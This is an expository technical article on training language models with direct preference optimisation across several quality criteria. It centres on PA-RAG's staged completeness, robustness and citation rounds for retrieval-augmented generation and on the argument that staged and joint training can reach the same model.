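# Training language models on several quality criteria with direct preference optimisation

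## What direct preference optimisation does, and what changes with several criteria

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model is trained on their choices to give answers a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

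The basic method assumes a single notion of "better", but users usually have several. For example, a system that answers questions from a set of documents should give the whole answer and cite the right document for each claim, but the answer that is best on one criterion can be poor on the other. Developers can train for one quality after another, train for all of them at once, or put off choosing the balance until the model is in use. Researchers disagree about which works best, and much of the disagreement stems from how the DPO loss behaves.

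### From comparisons to a loss

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To learn from such pairs one needs a rule connecting people's choices to a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good an answer is. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

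The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding a hundred to both rewards doesn't change the chance, and this property makes DPO possible.

The goal of training is high reward with limited drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

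Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate good answers). The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is included because a learned reward is reliable only for answers resembling the ones people compared, and because without the penalty the model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

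This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the goal for each prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model in training. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no model does better than $\pi^*$.

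Unfortunately $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so computing the solution this way is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

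$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer and $\hat r_l$ is that of the rejected one. An answer's implicit reward is β times its log ratio, which is its log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the reference model.

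A pair with invented numbers shows the loss at work, using β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. At the start the trained model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. Some training later:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −40 | −35 |
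| Log probability, trained model | −38 | −43 |
| Log ratio | +2 | −8 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The gap in implicit reward (the margin) is now 1.0, the predicted chance is 73%, and the loss has fallen to 0.313.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the chosen answer had fallen to −42 and the rejected one to −47, the margin would still be 1.0 and the loss would be the same, although the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. A falling loss therefore means that the model orders the answers better, but not necessarily that it writes the chosen answer more often.

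Each pair also changes the model less as the model learns to rank it correctly. The gradient is multiplied by the predicted chance of the wrong choice, which falls from 0.5 at the start of the example to 0.27 at the end. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this factor, the model summarised Reddit posts with long strings of the word "when".

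A margin of 1.0 requires a gap of 10 between the log ratios when β is 0.1, but a gap of only 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore fits the same preferences while moving the model less far from the reference.

### One question, three answers

Nothing in the derivation specifies what the reward is a reward for. That comes entirely from the labels, and labels can disagree.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system places documents in the prompt and a language model, the generator, answers from them. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example question "When did the US break away from England?" The question is ambiguous, so a full answer gives both the declaration of independence on July 2, 1776, and the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783. In the example, two documents support the 1776 date and a third supports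 the 1783 date. Suppose we have three answers to this question.

| Answer | What it contains | Dates covered | Claims with correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscited | Both dates, with the citations swapped | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Good | Both dates, each with the right documents | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Thin | The 1776 date only, with the right documents | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

On completeness, the good and miscited answers tie and the thin one comes last. On citations, the good and thin answers tie and the miscited one comes last.

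*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) describes how to turn such scores into training data. Two answers to the same prompt yield one preference pair for each criterion, except where their scores tie. The good and thin answers therefore yield a preference pair for completeness only, and the good and miscited answers yield one for citations only. The miscited and thin answers yield two preference pairs with opposite labels, which makes them a conflicting pair.

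Swapping the chosen and rejected answers flips the sign of the margin. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the original and swapped labels push the model equally hard in opposite directions, so if they have equal weight, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the two losses are exact negatives of each other. This is slightly too strong, because $-\log\sigma(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ do not sum to zero, but the losses do push the model in opposite directions at every margin $m$.

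Some criteria conflict much more often than others. In HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people scored on five qualities, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favour different answers in about 3% of the pairs labelled for both, while helpfulness and brevity do so in 77%. If longer answers are counted as better instead, the second figure falls to 23%. Li and colleagues found conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. Adding criteria also makes conflicts more common. In Li and colleagues' version of HelpSteer, the share of conflicting pairs rises from 12% with three criteria to 18% with five.

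One way to settle a conflict between criteria is to give each criterion a weight, with the weights summing to one, and use the weighted sum of the separate rewards as the combined reward. Suppose the rewards are the fractions in the table above and completeness has weight $w$. Then the miscited answer has a combined reward of $w$, the thin one $1 - w/2$, and the good one 1. The thin answer ranks above the miscited one when $w$ is less than two thirds, and below it when $w$ is greater. No choice of weights ranks either of them above the good answer.

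The general term for this is dominance. As defined in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto front. Here the good answer dominates the other two, so it is the only one on the front. If the good answer is unavailable, perhaps because the model cannot yet write it, the miscited answer and the thin answer make up the front, and the choice between them depends only on the weights.

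Researchers mostly apply the idea to models rather than to single answers. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a separate model for each setting of the weights and compare the resulting fronts. A method is better if its front lies further out, meaning it gives more of one quality for the same amount of the other.

Staged training, one of the two main ways to train on several criteria, runs a separate round of DPO for each criterion. With the same three answers, a completeness round would teach the model to prefer the good answer over the thin one, and the miscited answer over the thin one. A citation round would then teach it to prefer both the good and the thin answers over the miscited one. The citation round usually uses the model from the completeness round as its reference, so every implicit reward starts again from zero. The new loss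 has no term for completeness, so only the drift penalty discourages the model from undoing what it learned in the first round. If the model gets worse on completeness as a result, that is called forgetting. Citation training might also make answers more complete, which is called transfer.

A lot depends on which pairs the developer includes. If every pair in a citation round compares a good answer with a miscited one, the round doesn't reward thin answers or directly train the model to forget what it learned earlier.

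Joint training uses the preferences for all criteria in one round, typically with a weight on each criterion's loss. The pair on which the criteria disagree then appears once in each order. With equal weights, the effects of its two labels cancel at the start of training, while the other two comparisons make the good answer more likely relative to the other two answers.

### What an overall label leaves out

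Asking people only which answer is better overall would be cheaper, but their choices wouldn't record the reasons for them. Suppose an annotator picks the thin answer over the miscited one. The reason might be the citations, the brevity or a more confident tone, but the recorded preference is the same in each case. Training on it with DPO makes the thin answer relatively more likely, along with everything else that distinguishes it from the miscited one, including the missing date.

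*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured what goes into such judgements. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, a different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, and a regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. In a further experiment, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text sounded assertive. The models used are now old, but the finding is about the annotators, and there is little reason to think people have become more careful since. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) still describes practitioners as lacking a clear understanding of what their feedback data encodes.

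More careful annotators would not remove the problem altogether. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues formally that, in general, no single reward can reproduce the orderings of several criteria. In the example, the miscited answer is more complete but the thin one has better citations, so a single reward per answer cannot rank them correctly on both criteria.

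Separate labels also have drawbacks. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that the cost of labelling grows in proportion to the number of criteria. People also don't judge each criterion independently. When Hosking and colleagues included texts written for a different prompt, crowdworkers rated them lower for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true.

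### Three criteria for answers from documents

Question answering from documents is a convenient test case because its criteria are unusually concrete. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) sets out three criteria.

Completeness, also called response informativeness, means that the response includes every correct short answer that the documents contain. For example, if the question asks for the name of the pirate in SpongeBob, a response that describes Patchy the Pirate accurately and at length but omits Burger Beard is incomplete.

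Robustness means that documents without the answer do not mislead the generator. Such noise can be on topic or entirely irrelevant, and on-topic noise seems more likely to mislead. One of their questions is who played Ingrid in the television series *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*. One document names both actresses who did. Another is about Erika Flores, who played a different character in the same series, and before preference training the generator answered "Erika Flores". Robustness is harder to judge from a single answer than completeness, because it concerns how the answer changes when the documents get worse.

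Citation quality means that the cited documents fully support each claim and that the answer cites nothing irrelevant. Gao and colleagues split this into two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement just as well without that passage, so a redundant source that supports the statement by itself does not lower precision. The thin answer about American independence scores 100% on both because neither measures what an answer omits.

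Completeness and robustness can also conflict. Wu and colleagues write that completeness encourages the generator to draw on more documents, while robustness requires it to ignore more of them. To address this, they trained in stages, with one round of DPO for completeness, then one for robustness, then one for citations.

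## Training one criterion at a time: completeness, then robustness, then citations

PA-RAG is a good test of staged training because Wu and colleagues scored their models after every round and also tried a different order and a mixed round. The work dates from December 2024 and appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. It uses Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are small and now old, so the comparisons between training recipes are more useful than the absolute scores.

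The argument for training in stages starts from the conflict between using more documents for completeness and ignoring more of them for robustness. Wu and colleagues argue that imitating good answers is not enough to teach a model both habits, because imitation doesn't compare better and worse answers, as DPO does. They run DPO in separate rounds because the preferences for the three criteria differ so much.

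### Conditions for a correct answer and a correct citation

Let $A = \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}$ be the short answers that the documents contain, and let $y$ be the generator's response. Wu and colleagues count the response as correct if it includes every one of them:

$$\forall a_i \in A:\; C(y, a_i) = \text{True}$$

For citations, they split the response into statements. Each statement has a claim $c_i$ and a set of cited documents $t_i$, whose members are $t_{i1}, t_{i2}$ and so on. The function $\phi(t, c)$ is 1 if the text $t$ fully supports the claim $c$, and 0 otherwise. The support condition is that the cited documents, joined together, support the claim:

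$$\phi(\mathrm{concat}(t_i),\, c_i) = 1$$

The relevance condition, which applies to each citation separately, excludes irrelevant ones:

$$\phi(t_{ij},\, c_i) = 1 \;\;\text{or}\;\; \phi(\mathrm{concat}(t_i \setminus t_{ij}),\, c_i) = 0$$

One of the test questions asks where Bristol Palin went to school. Document 1 mentions West Anchorage High School and Wasilla High School, and document 2 mentions Juneau-Douglas High School. Document 3 describes Wasilla High School without mentioning Bristol Palin. Before preference training, Llama-2-13B answered in one sentence that she attended West Anchorage and graduated from Wasilla in May 2009, and it cited documents 1 and 3. The answer is incomplete because it omits Juneau-Douglas. The citations meet the support condition, since document 1 contains everything in the sentence, but they fail the relevance condition, since document 3 does not support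 the claim and document 1 is enough without it.

The scores turn these all-or-nothing conditions into percentages. Exact match is the share of the short answers that appear word for word in the response, which here is two out of three. Citation recall is 100%, because the only statement has full support, and citation precision is 50%, because one of the two citations is irrelevant. Under two further rules from Gao and colleagues, a statement with no citation scores 0 for recall, and a relevant citation scores 0 for precision if the cited documents don't fully support the statement. After all three rounds of DPO, the model named all three schools and cited only documents 1 and 2.

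In practice, TRUE computes $\phi$. This is an 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) still uses both the measures and TRUE. Wu and colleagues use TRUE to build their training data as well as to score the results, so their citation scores are less independent than they look.

The documents often don't contain all the answers, which limits exact match in practice. Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages from Wikipedia cover only 56.8% of the short answers in ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several answers each, so a score in the forties on ASQA is closer to the practical maximum than it seems. Wu and colleagues also don't score robustness separately. They test on ordinary search results, where a low exact match could mean that the generator overlooked a useful document or that a useless one misled it.

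### Building the data for each round

The training consists of one round of supervised fine-tuning and three rounds of DPO, each with its own data.

| Round | Size | Learning rate | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58,858 examples | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| Completeness | 11,788 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Incomplete answer, written with some useful documents missing |
| Robustness | 13,399 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Incomplete answer, written with noisy documents present |
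| Citations | 22,525 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Faulty citation only |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the basic skill of using and citing documents. Wu and colleagues took questions with known short answers from the public datasets ASQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions. For each question they retrieved 100 passages, kept the ones that contained a short answer, and selected up to five that together covered all the short answers. GPT-3.5 then wrote a response from these passages, with the short answers in its prompt as a hint.

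Even with that help, GPT-3.5 cited poorly, so a program repaired the citations. It used TRUE to test whether the cited documents supported each claim. If they didn't, it tried other combinations of the documents in the prompt (five documents have 31 possible combinations) until it found one that did. It then checked the citations one at a time and removed irrelevant ones. Only responses that contained every short answer and had no faulty citations went into the training set.

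For the completeness round, the chosen answer is another complete response written by GPT-3.5, with repaired citations. To get a rejected answer, Wu and colleagues removed some of the useful documents, had the fine-tuned generator answer from the rest, and kept the result if it was incomplete. The training prompt contains the full set of documents, so the rejected answer appears to overlook information the generator had. Its citations must be renumbered to match the full set. If documents 1 and 3 are missing, the generator sees documents 2, 4 and 5 as 1, 2 and 3. When it cites its second document, the program changes the citation to document 4.

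The robustness prompts add four noisy documents to the useful ones. Two come from the top 100 results for the same question but do not contain a short answer, and two come from the results for other questions. The chosen answer is the one from the completeness data, which GPT-3.5 wrote without the noisy documents. The rejected answer is an incomplete one that the fine-tuned generator wrote with the noisy documents in its prompt.

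The citation pairs are much narrower because the two outputs differ only in the citation. After the completeness and robustness rounds, Wu and colleagues have the generator answer the questions again and keep the responses that contain every short answer. Wherever the program finds a faulty citation, they add the response up to that point to the prompt, then use the corrected citation as the chosen output and the faulty one as the rejected output. These pairs therefore cannot directly favour a longer, shorter or differently worded answer. *SelfCite* (2025) later used a similar idea with whole responses, pairing the same statements with better and worse citations, and trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

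The completeness and robustness pairs isolate their criteria less well. Chosen answers have perfect citations by construction, while the rejected answers in the ASQA completeness pairs have a citation recall of 78% and a precision of 76%. A model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs partly by citing better. The robustness pairs also reward completeness, because an answer is rejected if it omits a short answer, whether or not a noisy document caused the omission. Both sets also pair GPT-3.5's writing with Llama's, although the fine-tuning round should have made the two more alike.

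Natural Questions supplies 92% of the preference pairs, which matters for the order experiment below. Wu and colleagues do not state which reference model each round uses. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a later study of staged DPO, uses the model from the previous stage as the reference, which is the usual choice.

### What each round added

These are the scores of Llama-2-7B on ASQA:

| After | Exact match | Citation recall | Citation precision |
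|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.61 | 20.51 | 34.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.98 | 75.69 | 70.17 |
| Completeness round | 43.95 | 77.68 | 68.32 |
| Robustness round | 46.37 | 75.25 | 71.58 |
| Citation round | 46.16 | 77.66 | 76.82 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in citations. It raised citation recall by 55 points, and the three rounds of DPO together added two more. DPO improved exact match more than fine-tuning did, with about two points from fine-tuning and eight from DPO.

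The headline results in Wu and colleagues combine the two. They report average gains of 13.97 points in exact match, 49.77 in citation recall and 39.58 in citation precision, all measured against the original models. Averaging their stage-by-stage scores over the three models and four test datasets separates the contributions:

| | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7.4 | 6.6 |
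| Citation recall | 46.3 | 3.5 |
| Citation precision | 32.4 | 7.2 |

Even the average gain of 7.4 points from fine-tuning somewhat overstates its effect. The original Llama-2-13B scored well below the smaller Llama-2-7B on every dataset, and fine-tuning brought it level, so its low starting score raises the average gain. The gain from DPO is much steadier, between 6.5 and 6.7 points of exact match for each of the three models. That is a little surprising, because Llama-2-7B wrote the rejected answers for all three, so the other two learned from another model's mistakes.

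The completeness round raised exact match for every model on every dataset, by 2.6 to 6.2 points. It also lowered citation precision in ten of the twelve cases, usually by a point or two, probably because fuller answers use more documents, which creates more chances for a stray citation. The robustness round raised exact match again in all twelve cases, by up to 3.2 points, and raised citation precision in eleven. A generator that has learned to ignore useless documents would presumably cite them less, though the better citations in the chosen answers may also have contributed.

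The citation round increased precision in all twelve cases, by 1.0 to 5.4 points, and changed exact match by no more than about a point in either direction. This is the paper's best evidence that a later round need not damage an earlier criterion. But the round used pairs that differ only in a citation and a learning rate ten times lower than in the previous rounds, both of which would limit forgetting. No experiment measured how much each helped. A citation round with whole answers and the ordinary learning rate might do more harm.

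The citation round slightly reduced recall in two of the cases. Llama-3-8B's recall fell from 82.91 to 81.26 on Natural Questions and from 75.14 to 74.07 on TriviaQA, the only test dataset with no questions in the training data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of improving recall and precision together. These are all single scores without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean very little.

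Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact match can't show whether a gain came from completeness or robustness. They also asked GPT-3.5 to compare answers from before and after DPO for correctness, use of valuable documents and resistance to irrelevant ones. It preferred the answers from after DPO in 65% to 75% of comparisons. This supports an overall improvement, but a combined verdict can't separate the two criteria either. Fluency, which they measured with an automatic score on ASQA, hardly changed for Llama-2-7B.

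The final models also compare well with earlier systems. On ASQA, the trained Llama-2-13B reached 46.53 for exact match and 80.68 for citation recall, compared with 31.61 and 58.77 for Self-RAG-13B, which ranks documents before it answers. The lead over RetRobust-13B, which had supervised training for robustness, was large on ASQA but only 0.4 points on TriviaQA.

### Changing the order, and mixing the pairs

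The evidence for this order comes from a smaller experiment, in which Wu and colleagues varied the completeness and robustness rounds on the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. They left out the citation round and reported only exact match.

| DPO after fine-tuning | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.98 | 42.76 | 54.59 | 68.51 |
| Completeness only | 43.95 | 47.75 | 60.11 | 71.61 |
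| Robustness only | 25.91 | 32.23 | 52.52 | 37.52 |
| Both, mixed in one round | 33.72 | 37.84 | 61.43 | 45.66 |
| Robustness, then completeness | 44.74 | 47.09 | 61.78 | 71.28 |
| Completeness, then robustness | 46.37 | 48.03 | 62.99 | 72.36 |

Training on completeness and then robustness scores highest on all four datasets. However, swapping the two rounds lowers the score by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and with one run per setting it is hard to be sure that the order caused the difference. (A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the order should make no difference.) The losses are large when the model is trained on robustness alone, which nearly halves the score on TriviaQA, or on both criteria mixed in one round, which leaves it worse than before DPO on three of the four datasets. The experiment therefore supports having a separate completeness round much more strongly than it supports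 putting that round first.

Wu and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing basic skills from advanced ones. They suggest that a model without completeness training does not learn to ignore only the irrelevant documents, so it ignores most documents, including useful ones. After completeness training, it can recognise the useful documents and ignore only the rest. They compare this to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easier material before harder material. They also argue that the opposite result would be "counterintuitive and inexplicable", which is a weak argument.

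The explanation is reasonable, but several details don't fit it well. The model had already practised using documents on almost 59,000 examples during fine-tuning. The chosen answer in every robustness pair contains all the short answers, so no pair rewards the model for ignoring a useful document. A completeness round after the robustness round quickly brought the TriviaQA score back up from 37.52 to 71.28, so the model probably hadn't lost the ability to use documents.

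The Natural Questions results are the biggest problem for the idea that the model learned to ignore most documents. Such a model should do badly there too, yet robustness training alone lowered its score by only two points. The mixed round raised the score to 61.43, better than completeness training alone and within 1.6 points of the best result. Natural Questions supplied about nine tenths of the pairs in these two rounds, while TriviaQA supplied none and its score fell furthest. This looks at least partly like a failure to generalise, where the model learned something that worked on the kind of question it saw most but carried over poorly to the others. Balancing the datasets, or counting how many useful documents the model cites after each round, would help to decide between the explanations, but Wu and colleagues report neither.

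DPO itself may also have contributed. The fine-tuned model wrote the rejected answers in both kinds of pair, but it wrote those in the robustness pairs for the same prompt used in training and those in the completeness pairs for a shorter one. Training on robustness straight after fine-tuning therefore lowers the probability of answers that the model currently tends to give. DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen answer, in which case probability shifts to other answers. It is unknown whether this happened here, but the log probabilities would show it.

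In the mixed round, Wu and colleagues pooled the two sets of pairs and trained on them together. They report no weights on the criteria and no separate tuning for the mixed data. The result is a reason for caution about simple pooling, but weak evidence about more careful joint training.

### Imitating the chosen answers instead

To test whether DPO mattered, Wu and colleagues repeated the completeness and robustness rounds as supervised training on the chosen answers alone. The completeness round raised exact match on ASQA only slightly, from 37.98 to 38.93, which is unsurprising because the new answers came from the same procedure as those in the original fine-tuning data. The robustness round then cut the score to 32.17, and scores on the other three datasets fell by 6.5 to 7.8 points. With DPO, the same sequence of rounds improved the scores on every dataset.

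Wu and colleagues call the drop catastrophic forgetting. That may be right, but it is a strange case, because the model got worse at giving complete answers while being trained on them. The target answers in the robustness round are complete answers from the completeness data with their citation numbers adjusted, and the main change is the noise in the prompt. Natural Questions fell as far as the other datasets, so its dominance in the training data can't be the reason. Robustness data did harm under supervised training and also under DPO when it came first, which suggests a problem with the data that a completeness round of DPO somehow protects against. The learning rate could also matter, but the paper does not give one for these supervised rounds.

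For citations, DPO's advantage over imitation is smaller. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the chosen outputs from all the preference data. This model's citation recall on ASQA was 72.61, against 77.66 for the full staged method. On WebQuestions it was 80.81, slightly better than the staged method's 79.36.

### Is it a curriculum?

Later work supports part of the curriculum explanation. *DACL-RAG* (2025), another method for training generators, reports that documents containing the answer help most early in training, when the model is learning to extract answers. It also reports that the model later needs practice on harder sets of documents. This order roughly matches the progression from completeness to robustness.

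Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, tested the idea more directly, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct answers and correct citations on questions that require several documents. In one run, every training prompt contained the full set of irrelevant documents. In a second, the number of irrelevant documents rose gradually. In a third, half the training used the easiest prompts and the other half used the hardest.

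On MuSiQue, the dataset where the untrained model did worst, a combined score for answers and citations rose from 25.6 to 46.2 when training used only hard prompts, to 51.1 when difficulty increased gradually, and to 54.5 when it jumped from easiest to hardest. Easy prompts clearly helped, and Huang and colleagues think this is because the model can learn to cite without also having to work out which documents are relevant. But they conclude that the benefit of ordering examples from easiest to hardest is "not conclusively supported" in this kind of training.

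The run with only hard prompts is some evidence against Wu and colleagues' explanation for PA-RAG. That model trained on noisy documents from the first step, and its score still rose by 20 points, so early noise does not always teach a model to ignore useful documents. The two studies differ in model, data and training method, so this result doesn't refute the explanation. But it suggests that the trouble came from the particular pairs, or from the way DPO uses them, and was not an inevitable result of teaching robustness early.

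### Where the citation round belongs

Three rounds can be run in six orders, but Wu and colleagues ran all three in only one. The citation round always comes last because its pairs are built from complete answers that the generator produces after its first two DPO rounds. Moving the round earlier would mean building new pairs from a weaker generator, and fewer of its answers would pass the completeness filter.

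The scores after each stage also give some reason to train citations last. The completeness round usually lowered citation precision, so it might undo part of an earlier citation round. But the robustness round usually raised precision, so a citation round between completeness and robustness might do no harm. Nobody has tested either order. Wu and colleagues don't report citation scores for their experiment on order, so it is unclear whether the model that trained on robustness first cited better or worse than the others.

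Trying every order would be tedious. Wu and colleagues list the four rounds of training as a limitation of their method, because each round needs its own search for good settings, and changing an early round can change the best settings for later ones.

### Later systems and deployment

Staged training has carried over from DPO to reinforcement learning in a modified form. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) first rewarded correct answers and correct citations together, using only questions that the documents could answer. They then mixed in unanswerable questions and added a reward for declining to answer them. The model learns to use documents before it learns when not to rely on them, as in PA-RAG. Unlike PA-RAG, this method keeps rewarding correct answers and citations in the second stage, so the model loses reward if it gets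 worse at either.

Sim and colleagues compared training with both stages to training with each stage alone, on three models and three datasets. The combination gave better refusals in all nine cases and the best overall score in most of them. The first stage used only 300 questions, compared with 3,000 in the second. However, the full method sometimes improved citations and refusals but made answers less correct, especially on short-answer questions and with weaker models.

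*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company where several of PA-RAG's authors worked. It describes a search system in which one component judges how complex a query is, others plan and carry out the searches, and a Writer composes the final answer. The paper presents PA-RAG as a way to train the Writer, using nearly the original recipe but with GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 writing the good answers. It calls for a "strict optimization sequence" of completeness, robustness and citations, and warns that changing the order can make the model worse, but reports no new experiment on this. In the original experiment, reversing the first two rounds lowered scores by less than two points, so "strict" seems too strong.

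Besides PA-RAG, Li, Cai and colleagues describe adversarial training to make the Writer robust. An attacking model generates misleading documents and shuffles the useful ones among them, and the Writer learns to give the same answer regardless. Other methods train the Writer on users' clicks and ratings, and train it jointly with the other components.

The paper also compares the whole system with Baidu's older web search. Professional annotators judged the two without knowing which was which, and the new system's wins minus its losses were 13% of comparisons on complex queries, 5% on moderately complex ones and zero on simple ones. In a live test on 1% of Baidu's search traffic, users changed their queries 1.45% less often, and the number of daily active users was 1.85% higher. Planning, tools and the switch from a list of links to a written answer could account for all of the improvement,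 so these results don't show how much staged preference training contributed. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the Writer that differ only in that training, and Li, Cai and colleagues report no such comparison.

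## The argument that stages reach the same result as joint training

If DPO trained models exactly as its derivation assumes, training in stages would produce the same model as joint training, whatever the order of the stages. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* and built a method on it, SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness in one stage and for safety in another. The proof is short and sound, but real training meets some of its assumptions only roughly and others hardly at all.

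### Why the rounds add up

Wachi and colleagues look for the model that maximises a reward $r$, minus the usual penalty for drift, while keeping its average on a second score $g$ above some minimum. The standard technique is to give the second score a weight λ and maximise $r + \lambda g$. A stricter minimum needs a larger λ. In their experiments $r$ is helpfulness and $g$ is safety, but $r$ could equally be completeness and $g$ citation quality.

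The best model for the combined reward follows from the same formula as before:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r + \lambda g}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda g}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need dividing by their total. Apart from that division, the first two factors on the right are the best model for $r$ alone, $\pi_r$. So

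$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda g}{\beta}\right)$$

A round of DPO for $g$ has exactly this solution if its reference model is $\pi_r$ and its setting is β/λ instead of β. The loss for the second round is therefore

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_r(y_w|x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_r(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

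where $y_w$ is now the better answer on $g$. The first reward doesn't appear because the new reference model already contains it.

Suppose the three answers about American independence are the only possible ones, the untrained generator gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and β and λ are both 1. The completeness reward doubles the weight of the two complete answers, and the citation reward triples the weight of the two correctly cited ones.

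| | Miscited | Good | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Completeness multiplier, exp(r) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Citation multiplier, exp(g) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After completeness only | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.176 |
| After completeness, then citations | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.290 |
| After citations only | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| After citations, then completeness | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.290 |
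| Joint training on r + g | 0.323 | 0.387 | 0.290 |

The completeness round turns the reference probabilities into weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, then divides them by their sum, 1.7. The citation round multiplies the results by 1, 3 and 3 and again divides by the sum. Joint training multiplies the reference probabilities by 2, 6 and 3 in one step. Both methods reach the same result because the order of multiplication doesn't matter and the divisions only rescale the weights.

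The argument depends on changing the reference model between rounds. If the citation round kept the original reference, its exact solution would be 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 regardless of where training started, and the completeness round would have had no effect.

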